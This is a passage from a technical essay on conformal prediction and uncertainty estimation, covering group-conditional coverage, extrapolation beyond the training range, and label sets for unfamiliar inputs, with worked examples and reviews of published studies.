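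The table gives the cost for α = 0.1. The last column assumes normal errors with the same spread for everyone.

| Smallest protected group | Level needed | Calibration cases for a finite interval | Width compared with the ordinary 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| 10% of patients | 99% | 99 | 1.6 |
| 2% of patients | 99.8% | 499 | 1.9 |
| 0.1% of patients | 99.99% | 9,999 | 2.4 |

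In the 2% row, the theorem would allow another method to narrow the intervals by only about 0.1%. If errors are not normal, the protection can require much wider intervals. Suppose 2% of patients have errors around 20 mmHg and everyone else has errors below 10 mmHg. With the absolute error as the score, the 99.8% cut-off lies among the errors of the 2%, so every patient gets an interval of roughly ±20 mmHg. The 2% now have their coverage, but their intervals are as wide as everyone else's, so the widths don't warn that their predictions are less reliable.

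The requirement is easier to meet if it covers only certain groups, such as groups of similar patients. Barber and colleagues compute a separate q for each sufficiently common group that contains the new patient, then use the largest. They prove that the intervals are reasonably short if the collection of groups is simple compared with the number of cases. But with 500 cases and records of 1,001 or more variables, even groups defined by distance are too varied, and the original lower bound applies again. None of these versions protects a group whose share is less than δ.

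### Where there are no data

An atypical input is often in a region with no cases, where the proof above applies directly. The earlier example of a straight line that might continue or level off after 20 shows this.

A finite interval in a region without data depends on an assumption. Suppose the data only include patients aged 40 and over, and the interval for a 40-year-old is ±8 mmHg. A doctor might assume that the model's errors grow by at most 0.5 mmHg for each year of age below 40. For a 17-year-old, that adds 11.5 mmHg, giving ±19.5 mmHg. The 0.5 is a judgement about people under 40, which data on older patients can make plausible but can't confirm.

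The records show no patients near 17, but concluding that the prediction is probably wrong requires assuming that errors grow with distance from the data. This assumption is often reasonable, but if the relation continues unchanged there, the warning is a false alarm. A coverage guarantee can't be used to tell which is the case.

### Guarantees for chosen groups and chosen shifts

Defenders of conformal prediction reply that there is a lot of room between an overall average and coverage at every input. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, describe that room with weights. Give each patient a weight f(X) that depends on the record, and require that

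average of f(X) × (hit − (1 − α)) = 0

where "hit" is 1 if the interval contains the outcome and 0 if not. If f is 1 for everyone, this is marginal coverage. If f is 1 for patients under 25 and 0 for the rest, it is coverage for the under-25s. Requiring it for every possible f is the same as coverage at every input, which is impossible, so the user chooses a smaller class of weights.

The method replaces the single cut-off q with one that varies with the input. It fits this cut-off to the calibration scores by quantile regression, using the chosen weights as the explanatory variables. The fit also includes the new case, paired with each candidate outcome in turn, as in full conformal prediction. For a finite list of groups, coverage is at least 1 − α in each group. Unlike group-wise calibration, the method allows groups to overlap, so a clinic can ask for coverage among women and among the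 under-25s at the same time.

The same weights describe a change in the mix of patients. If f is 10 for teenagers and 1 for adults, the guarantee covers a clinic in which teenagers are ten times as common relative to adults as they were in the calibration data. The user doesn't have to know which shift will happen, as long as the chosen class of shifts includes it.

Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on the 1,994 communities that Colombo also used, predicting violent crime rates from demographic data. They required 90% coverage under weights for racial make-up and allowed a looser adjustment for the other variables. Their method met the target under the racial weights, and ordinary split conformal prediction missed it. For the other variables, they can only estimate how far coverage departs from the target. Estimated coverage was below 90% for communities with older populations and above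 90% for rich ones, and it closely matched the measured coverage at the two points they checked. But each check was a broad average, equivalent to about 275 of the 694 test communities.

In another test, a network had to recognise from microscope images which of 1,339 genetic treatments a cell had received. The network was trained on images from 37 laboratory experiments, and 14 further experiments supplied the calibration and test images. Coverage with split conformal prediction varied widely between these 14 experiments, while coverage with the new method was close to 90% in all of them. This is good evidence that the new method can correct for differences between known sources. But the calibration set included labelled images from the same 14 experiments, so the result doesn't show what coverage would be in a new experiment.

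That limit exists because a weight can make existing patients count for more but can't create new ones, so no weighting makes a calibration set of adults represent the teenagers in a clinic. The guarantee for shifts also assumes that patients with the same record respond as before, so it doesn't cover a change in the tablet's dose. If "under 18" is listed as a group but has too few calibration cases, the interval is infinite, as in group-wise calibration.

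Adding every conceivable group to the class doesn't work either, because once there are more than n independent weights, the regression can fit every score exactly and the interval is always the whole number line. Gibbs and colleagues avoid this by penalizing complicated cut-offs, but then coverage is no longer exact. In their simulations where no variable was related to the outcome, adding more variables lengthened the intervals and increased the worst-case gap between coverage and the target. They advise using knowledge of the subject to choose the class.

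### How readers misunderstand the guarantee

*Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, a post by Jessica on a Columbia University statistics blog, lists mistakes from papers about medical uses. One is the belief that conformal prediction measures uncertainty for each individual. Her example is a *Nature Medicine* commentary that recommends it as a source of personalised measures of uncertainty. She suspects that people confuse using a patient's information to construct a prediction set with guaranteeing coverage for that patient. A patient's record may give her a narrower interval than her neighbour's, but the 90% coverage is still an average over all patients.

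Jessica also criticises sceptics for the opposite mistake of rejecting the whole approach because its simplest version has only marginal coverage. Gibbs and colleagues show that guarantees also exist for groups, labels and classes of shifts. But she adds that all of these require the user to decide which groups or shifts matter, so none is robust to shift without added knowledge.

The nonconformity score only compares a candidate outcome with the model's prediction, so an outcome the model confidently predicts gets a low score even for a patient unlike anyone in the training data. Some papers mistakenly describe the score as a measure of how strange a new patient is compared with the training data, as if it could detect distribution shift.

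A score that adapts to the input doesn't restore the guarantee under distribution shift. If calibration on adults gives a multiplier q of 3 and the difficulty estimate for the 17-year-old is 2 mmHg, her interval is the prediction ± 6 mmHg. If the model's errors for teenagers are typically around 20 mmHg, the difficulty estimate would have to be about 7 mmHg for the interval to be wide enough. Whether it is that high depends on how the difficulty model extrapolates to ages outside its training data, which calibration on adults cannot test.

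## Numerical intervals outside the range of the training data

A finite interval at an input outside the range of the training data depends on an assumption, as it did for the 17-year-old. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, call any inference at such inputs extrapolation. The assumption can be a formula for the whole relation, such as a straight line; a property that carries over beyond the data, such as smoothness or a repeating pattern; or a known mechanism. For example, physicists can use the gravitational constant measured in a laboratory to calculate the energy for a rocket launch because they know the laws that connect the two. Most prediction models assume that some property carries over without stating it, and the assumption differs from model to model.

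### What common models do past the edge

A tree-based model splits the inputs into groups at cut-offs and predicts from the training cases in the same group as the new one. An input beyond the last cut-off falls in the outermost group, however far away it is. Suppose the inputs run from 1 to 20, the outcomes scatter around the line y = x with a standard deviation of 1, and the outermost group holds the inputs 18, 19 and 20. A forest of such trees that estimates the 5% and 95% quantiles gives the same interval, about 16.9 to 21.1, at x = 20, 40 and 4,000.

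In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) fitted three kinds of quantile model to data from a cubic curve with inputs between −2 and 2, then compared their predictions over a wider range. The linear model's predictions followed a straight line throughout, and the forest's were constant outside the training range. A small neural network matched the curve almost perfectly inside that range and behaved arbitrarily outside it. Shen and Meinshausen add that constant predictions can be an advantage, because a forest never predicts an outcome outside the range of outcomes in its training data.

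Pfister and Bühlmann say that neural networks extrapolate linearly. Many networks fit functions made of straight pieces, and the last piece continues forever with whatever slope it had after training. Two networks that agree on all the training data can therefore differ greatly outside its range.

A model that predicts the two ends of an interval separately also extrapolates them separately. Suppose outcomes become less noisy as the input grows, and the fitted ends are x − (3 − 0.1x) and x + (3 − 0.1x). The interval is 2 wide at x = 20 and 0 wide at x = 30. Beyond that, the lower end is above the upper end, which statisticians call quantile crossing. The conformal step in conformalized quantile regression moves both ends by a constant amount computed from calibration cases inside the training range, so it can move the crossing to a larger x but can't prevent it.

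### Difficulty estimates, ensembles and distances

A learned difficulty estimate comes from a second model, which extrapolates by the same rules as the first. Suppose the first model's typical error is 8 mmHg for 80-year-olds and 4 mmHg for 40-year-olds, the youngest patients in the trial. A tree-based difficulty model gives a 17-year-old the same estimate as a 40-year-old, 4 mmHg. A linear one continues the trend of 0.1 mmHg per year and gives her 1.7 mmHg. The calibration step multiplies every estimate by the same q, so the linear model makes her interval less than half as wide as that of any patient in the trial.

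Ensembles can do better. Shen and Meinshausen suggest that the erratic behaviour of neural networks could serve as a measure of uncertainty, if one compares several networks trained on different subsamples or from different random starting points. But the members differ only as much as their shared design allows. Refitted trees all predict a constant beyond the edge of the training data, so their spread is constant there too. Refitted straight lines spread apart, but slowly. With twenty cases on the line y = x, the standard deviation between refitted lines is about 1.2 at x = 40. Calibration inside the range multiplies the spread by about 6, because it has to cover the noise as well, so the half-width at 40 is about 7. If the true relation is flat after x = 20, the prediction at 40 is wrong by 20.

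The spread can also be too small even when it increases in the right places. Azizi and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison in which this happened with an ensemble of neural networks, whose disagreement was too small by a very large factor.

Models of atoms and materials often use a measure of distance instead. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, show that several direct uncertainty formulas have the same form:

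uncertainty² = α² × (distance of the new input from the training inputs)²

Here α is a constant that the user calibrates on held-out cases, and is unrelated to the error level. The distance is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the training data. In one illustration, a new point is equally far from two groups of training points by ordinary distance, but its Mahalanobis distance from the compact group is more than three times as large as from the spread-out group. Like other distance-based estimates, the formula hardly depends on the training outcomes.

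For a neural network, the inputs to this formula are the numbers in its last hidden layer. That makes the calculation fast, but an atypical input gets a large uncertainty only if it also produces unusual numbers in that layer. Gaussian process regression predicts from the similarity between the new input and the training inputs, and its uncertainty rises as that similarity falls. With common similarity measures that decrease with distance, the uncertainty levels off at a ceiling that depends on the modeller's assumptions, after which moving further from the training data no longer widens the interval.

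The table compares four kinds of 90% interval on the data with inputs from 1 to 20. In the last row, the half-width is proportional to the distance from the middle of the data, with a multiplier that gives 90% coverage inside the range.

| Interval based on | At x = 20 | At x = 40 | Contains 40 (the line continues) | Contains 20 (flat after 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two straight quantile lines | 18.4 to 21.6 | 38.4 to 41.6 | Yes | No |
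| Tree-based quantiles | 16.9 to 21.1 | 16.9 to 21.1 | No | Yes |
| Spread of refitted lines | 17.4 to 22.6 | 33 to 47 | Yes | No |
| Distance alone | 12.6 to 27.4 | 17 to 63 | Yes | Yes |

The first two intervals stay narrow, and the third widens too little to cover the plateau. The fourth is wide enough at x = 40 but misses the plateau at x = 100. It also performs badly on ordinary inputs. At x = 11, close to the middle, its half-width is only 0.4 and it contains about 30% of the outcomes.

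### Coverage at growing distances from the data

Azizi and colleagues tested their combination of a noise estimate and ensemble spread in simulations with the same amount of noise at every input. They generated 5,000 cases at a time, with inputs from a normal distribution centred on zero, and measured how often 90% intervals contained the outcome at inputs increasingly far from zero.

Conformalized quantile regression had good coverage where the data were dense and too little where they were sparse or absent. The combined intervals kept coverage close to 90% throughout. Results with up to 20 input variables were similar. According to Azizi and colleagues, intervals based on ensemble spread alone have the opposite bias. They are too narrow where cases are plentiful and too wide where they are few, because a single multiplier has to scale the intervals in both regions.

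They give a reason to expect quantile regression to fail in this way. The proofs that it reaches the right coverage at each input assume that training cases keep accumulating around that input. In any finite data set, some inputs have almost no neighbours, and nothing in the method makes the interval wider there. They conjecture that for nearly every source of data and every sample size there is a distance beyond which coverage falls short by a fixed amount, and leave the proof to future work.

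Another of their simulations is weaker evidence than it seems, because noise alone can explain the low coverage. They report that conformal intervals of constant width, with a target coverage of 90%, cover at most 70% of outcomes at inputs beyond 2 in either direction. But the noise in this simulation has a standard deviation of 1 + |x|, so a constant-width interval with 90% overall coverage needs a half-width of about 3.1 even if the prediction is perfect. At x = 2 the standard deviation is 3, and such an interval contains 69% of outcomes. The inputs also aren't outside the training data, since about 160 of the 3,500 training cases would lie beyond 2.

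The simulated relation also followed the same formula at every distance, so the tests don't include a curve that changes just past the edge of the training data. The theory doesn't cover that case either, because it proves correct coverage at an input only if the models converge to the true relation there.

Their real-data benchmark used random splits, but a case study on house prices in Ames, Iowa, came closer to practice by testing on later sales. They built 90% intervals once from two predictors and once from all of about 80:

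| Predictors | Interval based on | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Noise estimate | 89% | $104,700 |
| Two | Ensemble spread | 87% | $107,900 |
| Two | Both | 89% | $98,600 |
| All | Noise estimate | 87% | $62,400 |
| All | Ensemble spread | 89% | $57,600 |
| All | Both | 89% | $56,700 |

The ensemble part of the combined interval was 0.03 times as large as the noise part with two predictors, and 7.7 times as large with all the predictors. This makes sense, because two facts about a house leave much of its price unexplained, while 80 allow many different models that fit equally well. A user could therefore use the ratio to tell whether a wide interval comes from noise or a lack of data. But this works only when both parts are estimated well, because the method also shifts weight to one part if the other is poorly estimated. All the coverage figures are within three percentage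 points of the target, and a later sale of an ordinary house is only a mild form of extrapolation.

### Tests on trees and abalone

Pfister and Bühlmann tested extrapolation on two sets of real measurements by leaving out whole ranges of the data. The first task was to predict the dry mass of a tree's foliage from the area of its crown. The second was to predict the age of an abalone, a shellfish, from its sex, length, diameter, height and four weights. They used quantile regression with forests and with neural networks, each with and without conformalization, at a target coverage of 80%.

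Each data set was divided into eight parts, and each part was used in turn to test a model trained on the other seven. This was done once with random parts and once with parts sorted by crown area or shell length. In the sorted version, the model tested on the largest trees had been trained only on smaller ones.

On random parts, all four methods had good coverage. On some of the sorted parts, coverage fell below the target. Conformalizing the intervals did not prevent this, because the calibration cases came from the same seven parts as the training cases. On one of the sorted abalone parts, the forest and neural network intervals behaved quite differently, although both had been fine on random parts. Pfister and Bühlmann conclude that none of these methods has a guarantee outside the training data and that they can fail severely there.

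Only the first and last of the eight sorted parts lie outside the range of the others. Each of the other six has data on both sides, which usually makes prediction easier, so it isn't surprising that only some parts had low coverage.

A second analysis ranked the individual trees and abalone by how much extrapolation each prediction involved, using a score, explained below, that needs no outcome for the new case. It then calculated coverage in a moving window of 100 trees or 400 abalone along this ranking. At low scores the standard intervals did about as well as intervals corrected for extrapolation. As the score rose, the standard intervals widened too little, and their coverage dropped below 80%. The corrected intervals widened enough or somewhat more than necessary, and their coverage rose above 80%.

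### Bounds from the flattest and steepest slopes

The correction assumes that the relation is nowhere steeper or flatter outside the data than it is somewhere inside. Let m be the smallest slope in the data and M the largest. From any training input x₀, the relation can then only climb at a rate between m and M on the way to a new input x. For an x above all the data, this gives

lower bound = largest value, over all x₀, of f(x₀) + m × (x − x₀)

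upper bound = smallest value, over all x₀, of f(x₀) + M × (x − x₀)

where f is the fitted relation. Every x₀ gives a valid limit, so the method keeps the tightest. At inputs inside the data the two bounds coincide with f, and nothing changes. With several input variables, the same rule applies to the slope in each direction.

Pfister and Bühlmann construct a prediction interval by using the slope assumption to bound the quantiles. With an 80% target, the interval runs from the lower bound of the 10% quantile to the upper bound of the 90% quantile. If both quantiles satisfy the assumption, coverage is at least 80% at every input, inside and outside the range of the training data. No method can guarantee this conditional coverage without assumptions.

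Suppose the relation is y = x up to x = 20 and flat afterwards, and the data run from x = 1 to 25, so the slopes in the data range from 0 to 1. Extending these slopes from the edge of the data, where y = 20, gives bounds at x = 40 of 20 + 0 × 15 = 20 and 20 + 1 × 15 = 35. With noise of standard deviation 1, the 80% interval is about 18.7 to 36.3. It contains the true value, 20, and is about seven times as wide as the intervals inside the data.

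If the data stop at 20, every slope in them is 1. The two bounds then meet at 40, and the interval there is 38.7 to 41.3, which is as narrow as inside the data and far from the truth. The assumption that slopes stay within the range seen in the data fails when something new happens beyond it, such as a threshold, a sudden jump, or a response that levels off. A second-order version limits how quickly the slope can change instead of the slope itself, but it also fails here because the slope is constant within the data.

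The gap between the two bounds is the extrapolation score. For a predicted average, Pfister and Bühlmann divide it by the standard deviation of the noise and advise caution when the result is above 1, because uncertainty about the relation may then exceed the noise. For the intervals on trees and abalone, they added the gaps of the two quantiles. Unlike a plain distance, the score ignores variables that don't affect the outcome, so a patient's unusual shoe size doesn't trigger a warning if shoe size is irrelevant.

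They compared the score with the distance to the nearest training case in simulations with 1,600 cases, where half of the test inputs lay outside the data. When they accepted predictions in order of distance, the error rose sharply after the first half. When they used the score instead, the error rose only after about three quarters, because the score also identified inputs outside the data where the bounds were tight. The bounds can be tight in a gap between two groups of cases. If the relation crosses the gap at the steepest slope found anywhere in the data, the bounds from the two sides meet, leaving only one possible path. But the simulations were designed to satisfy the slope assumption, which favours the score. In the example with data up to 20, the score at x = 40 is zero, while the distance to the nearest case is 20.

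The slopes are also estimates. Pfister and Bühlmann fit small polynomials to the model's predictions in neighbourhoods chosen by a random forest, and smooth the results. Too much smoothing hides steep stretches and makes the bounds too narrow, while a single slope wrongly estimated as very steep can make them too wide. If the estimated lower bound is above the upper one, the procedure replaces both with their average, which removes the warning at that input. The proof that the estimated intervals reach the target applies only as the data set grows and the estimated slopes converge to the true ones.

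They consider the preserved coverage on trees and abalone evidence that the slope assumption holds for both. That is reasonable for the ranges they left out, where they had outcomes to check. They acknowledge that the assumption can't be checked for a tree larger than any in the data set. But the correction makes the assumption explicit, so a forester can judge whether foliage might grow differently on very large trees.

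### When the noise shows what lies past the edge

The data sometimes contain information about the relation between X and the outcome slightly outside their own range. Most regression models assume that the outcome is g(X) + noise, where g is the true relation. Shen and Meinshausen instead consider g(X + noise), where the noise is added to X before g is applied.

For example, suppose patients take recorded doses of up to 20, but each absorbs up to 3 units more or less than recorded. The effect equals the absorbed dose up to 20 and rises half as fast after that. Among patients with a recorded dose of 20, the effects then range from 17 to 21.5. If the effect kept rising at the same rate, they would range from 17 to 23. The lopsided scatter at 20 shows that the curve bends, even though no recorded dose is above 20. With the usual kind of noise, which is added to the effect rather than the dose,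 the scatter at 20 would look the same whether or not the curve bends.

To use this information, a model has to fit the whole distribution of outcomes at each input, because an average or a few quantiles would lose most of it. The engression method trains a neural network that takes the input together with random numbers and returns a random outcome. Running the network many times for one patient gives a sample of possible outcomes, from which one can calculate an interval. The training score rewards generated outcomes close to the observed one, with a correction that removes the advantage of making them all the same.

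Shen and Meinshausen prove that this can recover the relation beyond the training range if the noise is added to the input before the relation applies and the relation always rises or always falls. More noise helps because the observed outcomes then reflect inputs further beyond that range. In the dose example, though, no patient absorbed more than 23 units, so the data contain nothing about an absorbed dose of 40. Shen and Meinshausen conclude from simulations and real data sets that noise of this kind is a suitable assumption for many real problems.

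If the noise actually enters after the relation is applied, their analysis of quadratic curves shows that engression extrapolates linearly outside the data. They consider this a useful baseline because ordinary regression can make arbitrarily large errors there, but the interval around that line would have the same weakness as any other linear extrapolation.

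## Label sets on unfamiliar inputs

Unlike a model that predicts numbers, a model that predicts labels may not have the right answer among its possible outputs. A model trained to tell pneumonia from bronchitis will still compute a probability for each when the patient has a collapsed lung. The prediction set may be empty or contain both labels, which warns the doctor, or it may contain one wrong label and give no warning. Which set the model produces depends on what the nonconformity score compares, where the input falls relative to the model's boundaries, and how strict the coverage target is.

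### One laboratory value, two scores

Suppose a laboratory value x is normally distributed in two equally common diseases, with a mean of 0 in disease 1, a mean of 4 in disease 2, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The model matches these distributions exactly, the calibration set is very large, and the target coverage is 99%.

The odds of disease 2 against disease 1 are then exp(4 × (x − 2)), which is 1 at x = 2 and rises steeply above it. If the score is one minus the label's probability, patients with disease 1 score worse as x increases. One in a hundred patients with disease 1 has a value above 2.33, where the probability of disease 1 is 21%. By symmetry, the cutoff for disease 2 is also 21%, so the set keeps every label with a probability of at least 21%. At x = 2 each label has a probability of 50%, so the set contains both. At x = 12 the probability of disease 1 is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸,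 so the set contains only label 2.

The score can instead be the distance between x and the mean of the disease. In either disease, 99% of patients lie within 2.58 of the mean, so the set includes a label if x is within that distance of its mean. A value of 2 is 2 away from both means, so the set includes both labels. A value of 12 is 12 away from one mean and 8 away from the other, so the set is empty.

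| Value x | Probability of disease 2 | Probability score, 99% | Distance score, 99% | Probability score, 95% | Distance score, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | Empty | Empty |
| 4 | 99.97% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | Almost exactly 100% | 2 | Empty | 2 | Empty |

Fewer than one in 10¹⁵ patients with disease 2 would have a value as high as 12, and such a value is even less likely with disease 1. The class probability still strongly favors disease 2 because it compares the two diseases only with each other. The distance score compares the patient with earlier patients who had each disease, so it can reject both.

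With the probability score, raising the target doesn't produce a warning at x = 12, because label 1 would stay in the set only at a target that required more than 10³² calibration patients. Lowering the target to 95% changes the set at x = 2. The model is right for 97.7% of patients, which is above that target, so patients it is undecided about get empty sets. With the distance score, an empty set at 95% can therefore mean either that the patient is unlike both groups or that the patient's value lies halfway between them.

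At the 99% target, the distance score gives both labels to 7.2% of ordinary patients and an empty set to another 0.5%, while the probability score gives both labels to 3.7% and never gives an empty set. The probability score therefore looks better on a test set of ordinary patients, because it meets the same target with fewer doubtful cases.

Distance also fails to flag unfamiliar patients who are close to familiar ones. If a third disease that isn't on the list has a mean of 6, about 72% of its patients lie within 2.58 of the mean of disease 2 and get the single label 2. No score computed from x alone can separate these patients from those with disease 2 who have high values.

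An input can also be unfamiliar in a way unrelated to the boundary. Suppose the record contains a second measurement with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both diseases, and a patient has a value of 10. The class probability doesn't depend on this measurement, so the patient gets both labels if x = 2 and only label 1 if x = 0, although the record is equally unusual in both cases. An unfamiliar input may therefore get a large set only because it happens to fall near a boundary. A score based on distance over both variables gives an empty set in both cases.

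### Unusual patients in intensive care

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) ran an early test on real patient records in *Trust Issues*. They trained models to predict death in hospital from 588 variables covering the first 48 hours of intensive care. The data came from two databases, one with 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital and the other with 38,072 stays at various US hospitals. They didn't compute prediction sets, but they tested the signals one would use to build them, including the top probability and the disagreement between several networks. For each signal, they estimated how often an unusual patient got a higher uncertainty than an ordinary one, where 50% is no better than guessing.

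In one test, they picked a variable at random and multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, as a faulty machine might. For most models the result fell well below 50% as the factor grew, meaning the models were more certain about the corrupted records than the real ones. The two-disease example suggests that this happens because multiplying a variable by 10,000 moves the patient far to one side of the boundary, where the class probability is close to 0 or 1.

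Four methods were exceptions. Two of them model the records and ignore the outcome. The third is an ensemble in which each member stays near its own random starting weights during training. The fourth, a network with random weights, was much worse than the others at predicting death.

In a second test, closer to everyday practice, Ulmer and colleagues left groups of patients out of the training data and then brought them back as unfamiliar inputs. The groups included newborns, patients of one sex or ethnicity, patients with planned admissions, and patients with diagnoses such as epilepsy or kidney failure. Only newborns stood out, and they also differed from the training patients on the largest share of variables. Even the two methods that model the records failed to distinguish the other groups from the training patients. When models were trained on one database and the other served as the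 unfamiliar data, those two methods did best.

These tests measure whether uncertainty distinguishes the new patients, not whether the predictions for them are wrong. A model trained without epilepsy patients may still predict their deaths accurately, in which case low uncertainty is correct. The corrupted records are stronger evidence, since a heart rate 10,000 times too high gives no sound basis for a prediction.

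In a two-label problem, the size of a prediction set built on class probabilities depends only on the top probability, which was among the signals that failed. That dependence isn't specific to networks from 2020, like these. Later work on prediction sets found similar problems. In 2026, Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues found wrong predictions with high credibility, and Chau and colleagues found that set size at a 90% target didn't identify unfamiliar images.

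### One point outside three classes

Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022) make the most direct criticism of conformal prediction on this question in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*. They argue that a model's average accuracy is no reason to trust it on a case that its data don't represent. Their opening example is a classifier that has more than 90% accuracy on ordinary test data but has not learned the true boundary, which is a circle. It labels one of two outlying points correctly and the other wrongly, and nothing in the data could have shown beforehand which label would be wrong.

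For the comparison with conformal prediction, they drew data from three normal distributions, coloured red, blue and orange, and trained a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier. This model fits a bell curve to each variable in each class and converts the results into class probabilities. They computed the score from these probabilities and tried error levels of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

At the 80% target, points near the boundaries got empty sets. At stricter targets, regions with several labels replaced the empty ones. The same change occurs at x = 2 in the two-disease example, and it reflects the model's accuracy relative to the target. Shahbazi and Asudeh call the empty sets faulty and note that adding up sorted probabilities, as APS does, removes them but widens the regions with several labels.

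They then look at a query point, q, which lies away from the training data on the orange side. The set for q contains only "orange" at all three error levels. Their own measure, which combines the distance to nearby training cases with the mixture of labels among them, gives q a high distrust value. They explain this value inconsistently, first placing q in an uncertain region and in the next sentence calling it an outlier outside any uncertain region. Only the second description fits the rest of their argument.

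The result for q is correct, and x = 12 shows that it wasn't an accident, but q is a single point chosen for illustration, with scores computed only from class probabilities. Shahbazi and Asudeh argue that "orange" could be wrong if the true boundary runs elsewhere, but they don't show that it is wrong. They tested their own measure on 60 synthetic and seven real data sets, including data on house prices, credit defaults and handwritten digits, but didn't compute prediction sets on them. The comparison therefore gives no estimate of how often conformal prediction misses an unfamiliar case that their measure would catch.

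The example doesn't support a general claim about conformal prediction either. A Gaussian naive Bayes classifier contains a bell curve for every class. If the score for each label were based on the height of its curve at the input, the set for q would be empty as long as q lay further out than nearly all the orange calibration points. Shahbazi and Asudeh say conformal prediction detects a lack of certainty but not a lack of data. This holds for the scores they used, but not for the distance score in the two-disease example.

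They criticise prediction intervals more by argument than by experiment. They argue that an interval comes from a model trained to do well on average, and that refitting this model on resampled data, however often, can't account for a region with no cases. This is nearly right, although refitted straight lines do spread apart a little beyond the data. They also write that their experiments showed intervals failing on outlying points, but the comparison covers only conformal prediction, class probabilities and a method that marks regions with too few cases. Pfister and Bühlmann's tests on held-out trees and abalone are better evidence on intervals than this comparison.

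### Using the level of the raw outputs

The energy-based score of Akhavan Attar and colleagues uses the level of the raw outputs, and it separated an easy image from a misclassified one with almost the same top probability. In their examples from a network trained on ImageNet, the energy version of APS gave a smaller set than plain APS for a clear picture of a macaw, a larger one for a hummingbird with an unusually thick beak, and a much larger one for a brain scan, which fits none of the 1,000 categories. Every label in the brain scan's set is wrong, but the user can tell from the set's size to ignore them all.

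Three pictures chosen as illustrations are weak evidence. Akhavan Attar and colleagues ran a larger test, in which they calibrated a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, and then gave it scenes from Places365. They measured only set size, because coverage means little when the true label is usually not one of the 100 categories. The table gives the average number of labels per set for three scores. SAPS is similar to RAPS, but it keeps only the top probability and replaces the others with a penalty for rank.

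| Score | Target | CIFAR-100, plain | Scenes, plain | CIFAR-100, with energy | Scenes, with energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS | 90% | 3.2 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 86.8 |
| APS | 95% | 6.9 | 14.9 | 6.5 | 93.4 |
| RAPS | 90% | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| RAPS | 95% | 8.2 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 9.1 |
| SAPS | 90% | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| SAPS | 95% | 7.5 | 8.8 | 5.9 | 9.5 |

Without the energy, APS sets were about twice as large for scenes as for ordinary images, while RAPS and SAPS sets were only 10% to 32% larger. With the energy, APS returned most of the 100 labels for a typical scene, a clear sign of uncertainty. The energy also widened the gap between scenes and ordinary images for RAPS and SAPS, but their sets for scenes had only five or six labels, which is also common for a difficult ordinary image.

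The difference comes from the scores. Low raw outputs raise an input's threshold, and an APS score can't exceed 1, so an APS set includes every label once the threshold passes 1. RAPS adds a rank penalty to keep sets short for ordinary images. With this penalty, a higher threshold lets in only a few more labels, so the sets also stay short for images the network should not label at all.

An average can also hide the cases that matter most. Akhavan Attar and colleagues want the set for an unfamiliar input to be empty or larger than usual, and rarely to contain just one or two labels. The averages address only the first aim, since an average of 86.8 out of 100 labels still allows about 13% of the scenes to have one or two labels. However, a short set for a scene isn't always wrong, because some CIFAR-100 categories, such as mountain, forest, castle and skyscraper, also occur in Places365.

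Their results for ordinary ImageNet pictures show how little set size can say about difficulty. They sorted 20,000 test images by the rank the network gave to the true label, with a 99% target:

| Score | Average set, true label ranked 1st | Average set, true label ranked 7th to 10th |
|---|---|---|
| APS | 39.1 | 37.7 |
| APS with energy | 32.3 | 37.1 |
| One minus the label's probability | 10.8 | 38.2 |
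| The same with energy | 9.2 | 40.0 |

Plain APS gave slightly larger sets to the easy images than to the difficult ones, and adding the energy corrected this. But the simple probability score without the energy separated easy from difficult images far better than APS did with it. The network ranked the true label below 100th for 66 images. None of the APS sets for these images contained the true label, with or without the energy, and their average size was close to 38, about the same as for other images. The energy made these sets larger than those of easy images, but a reader looking at one set would have no reason to distrust it.

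### When the energy points the wrong way

Raw outputs are a useful signal only if they are low for unfamiliar inputs. Whether they are depends on how the model produces them, as the two-disease example shows. Suppose one model gives disease 1 a raw output of 0 and disease 2 a raw output of 4x − 8, as a logistic regression would. Another gives each disease a raw output of minus half the squared distance between x and that disease's mean. Both models compute the same class probabilities at every x. The table gives each model's energy-based score −F(x), which is supposed to be high for familiar inputs.

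| Model | −F at x = 4, a typical value in disease 2 | −F at x = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line outputs | 8 | 40 |
| Outputs from squared distance | 0 | −32 |

At x = 12, the distance model's energy is a warning, and its threshold is high enough to keep both labels. The straight-line model scores x = 12 as five times more familiar than a typical patient with disease 2, so its threshold falls to a fifth. The set can then only get smaller, and a procedure that always keeps the best label returns label 2 alone.

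Akhavan Attar and colleagues present this growth as an advantage because the top probability stops changing once it is close to 1, whereas the energy-based score keeps rising as an input moves away from the boundary. In a familiar region, the rising score separates easy cases from borderline ones. Beyond the data, however, an input can be far from the boundary because it is unlike anything in training. They also cite a 2019 result that common networks make high-confidence predictions far from their training data. Such networks extend their outputs in straight lines, as the logistic regression does.

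This problem probably didn't arise with scenes because a network trained on small pictures of objects responds to them more weakly, which lowers all the raw outputs. A corrupted laboratory value is more like x = 12 than a scene. A hospital that tests the energy score only on photographs of the wrong kind would therefore learn little about how the score responds to a misplaced decimal point.

### New clinics and different mixtures of cases

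When a whole stream of cases changes, one can also measure how often the label sets omit the true label. Kasa and Taylor (2023) did this in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* for several conformal methods and several families of image networks, and describe their work as the first such test on large data sets and models. Coverage fell greatly under distribution shift, below the level guaranteed for exchangeable data. It also fell short for many individual categories when some categories had far more examples than others.

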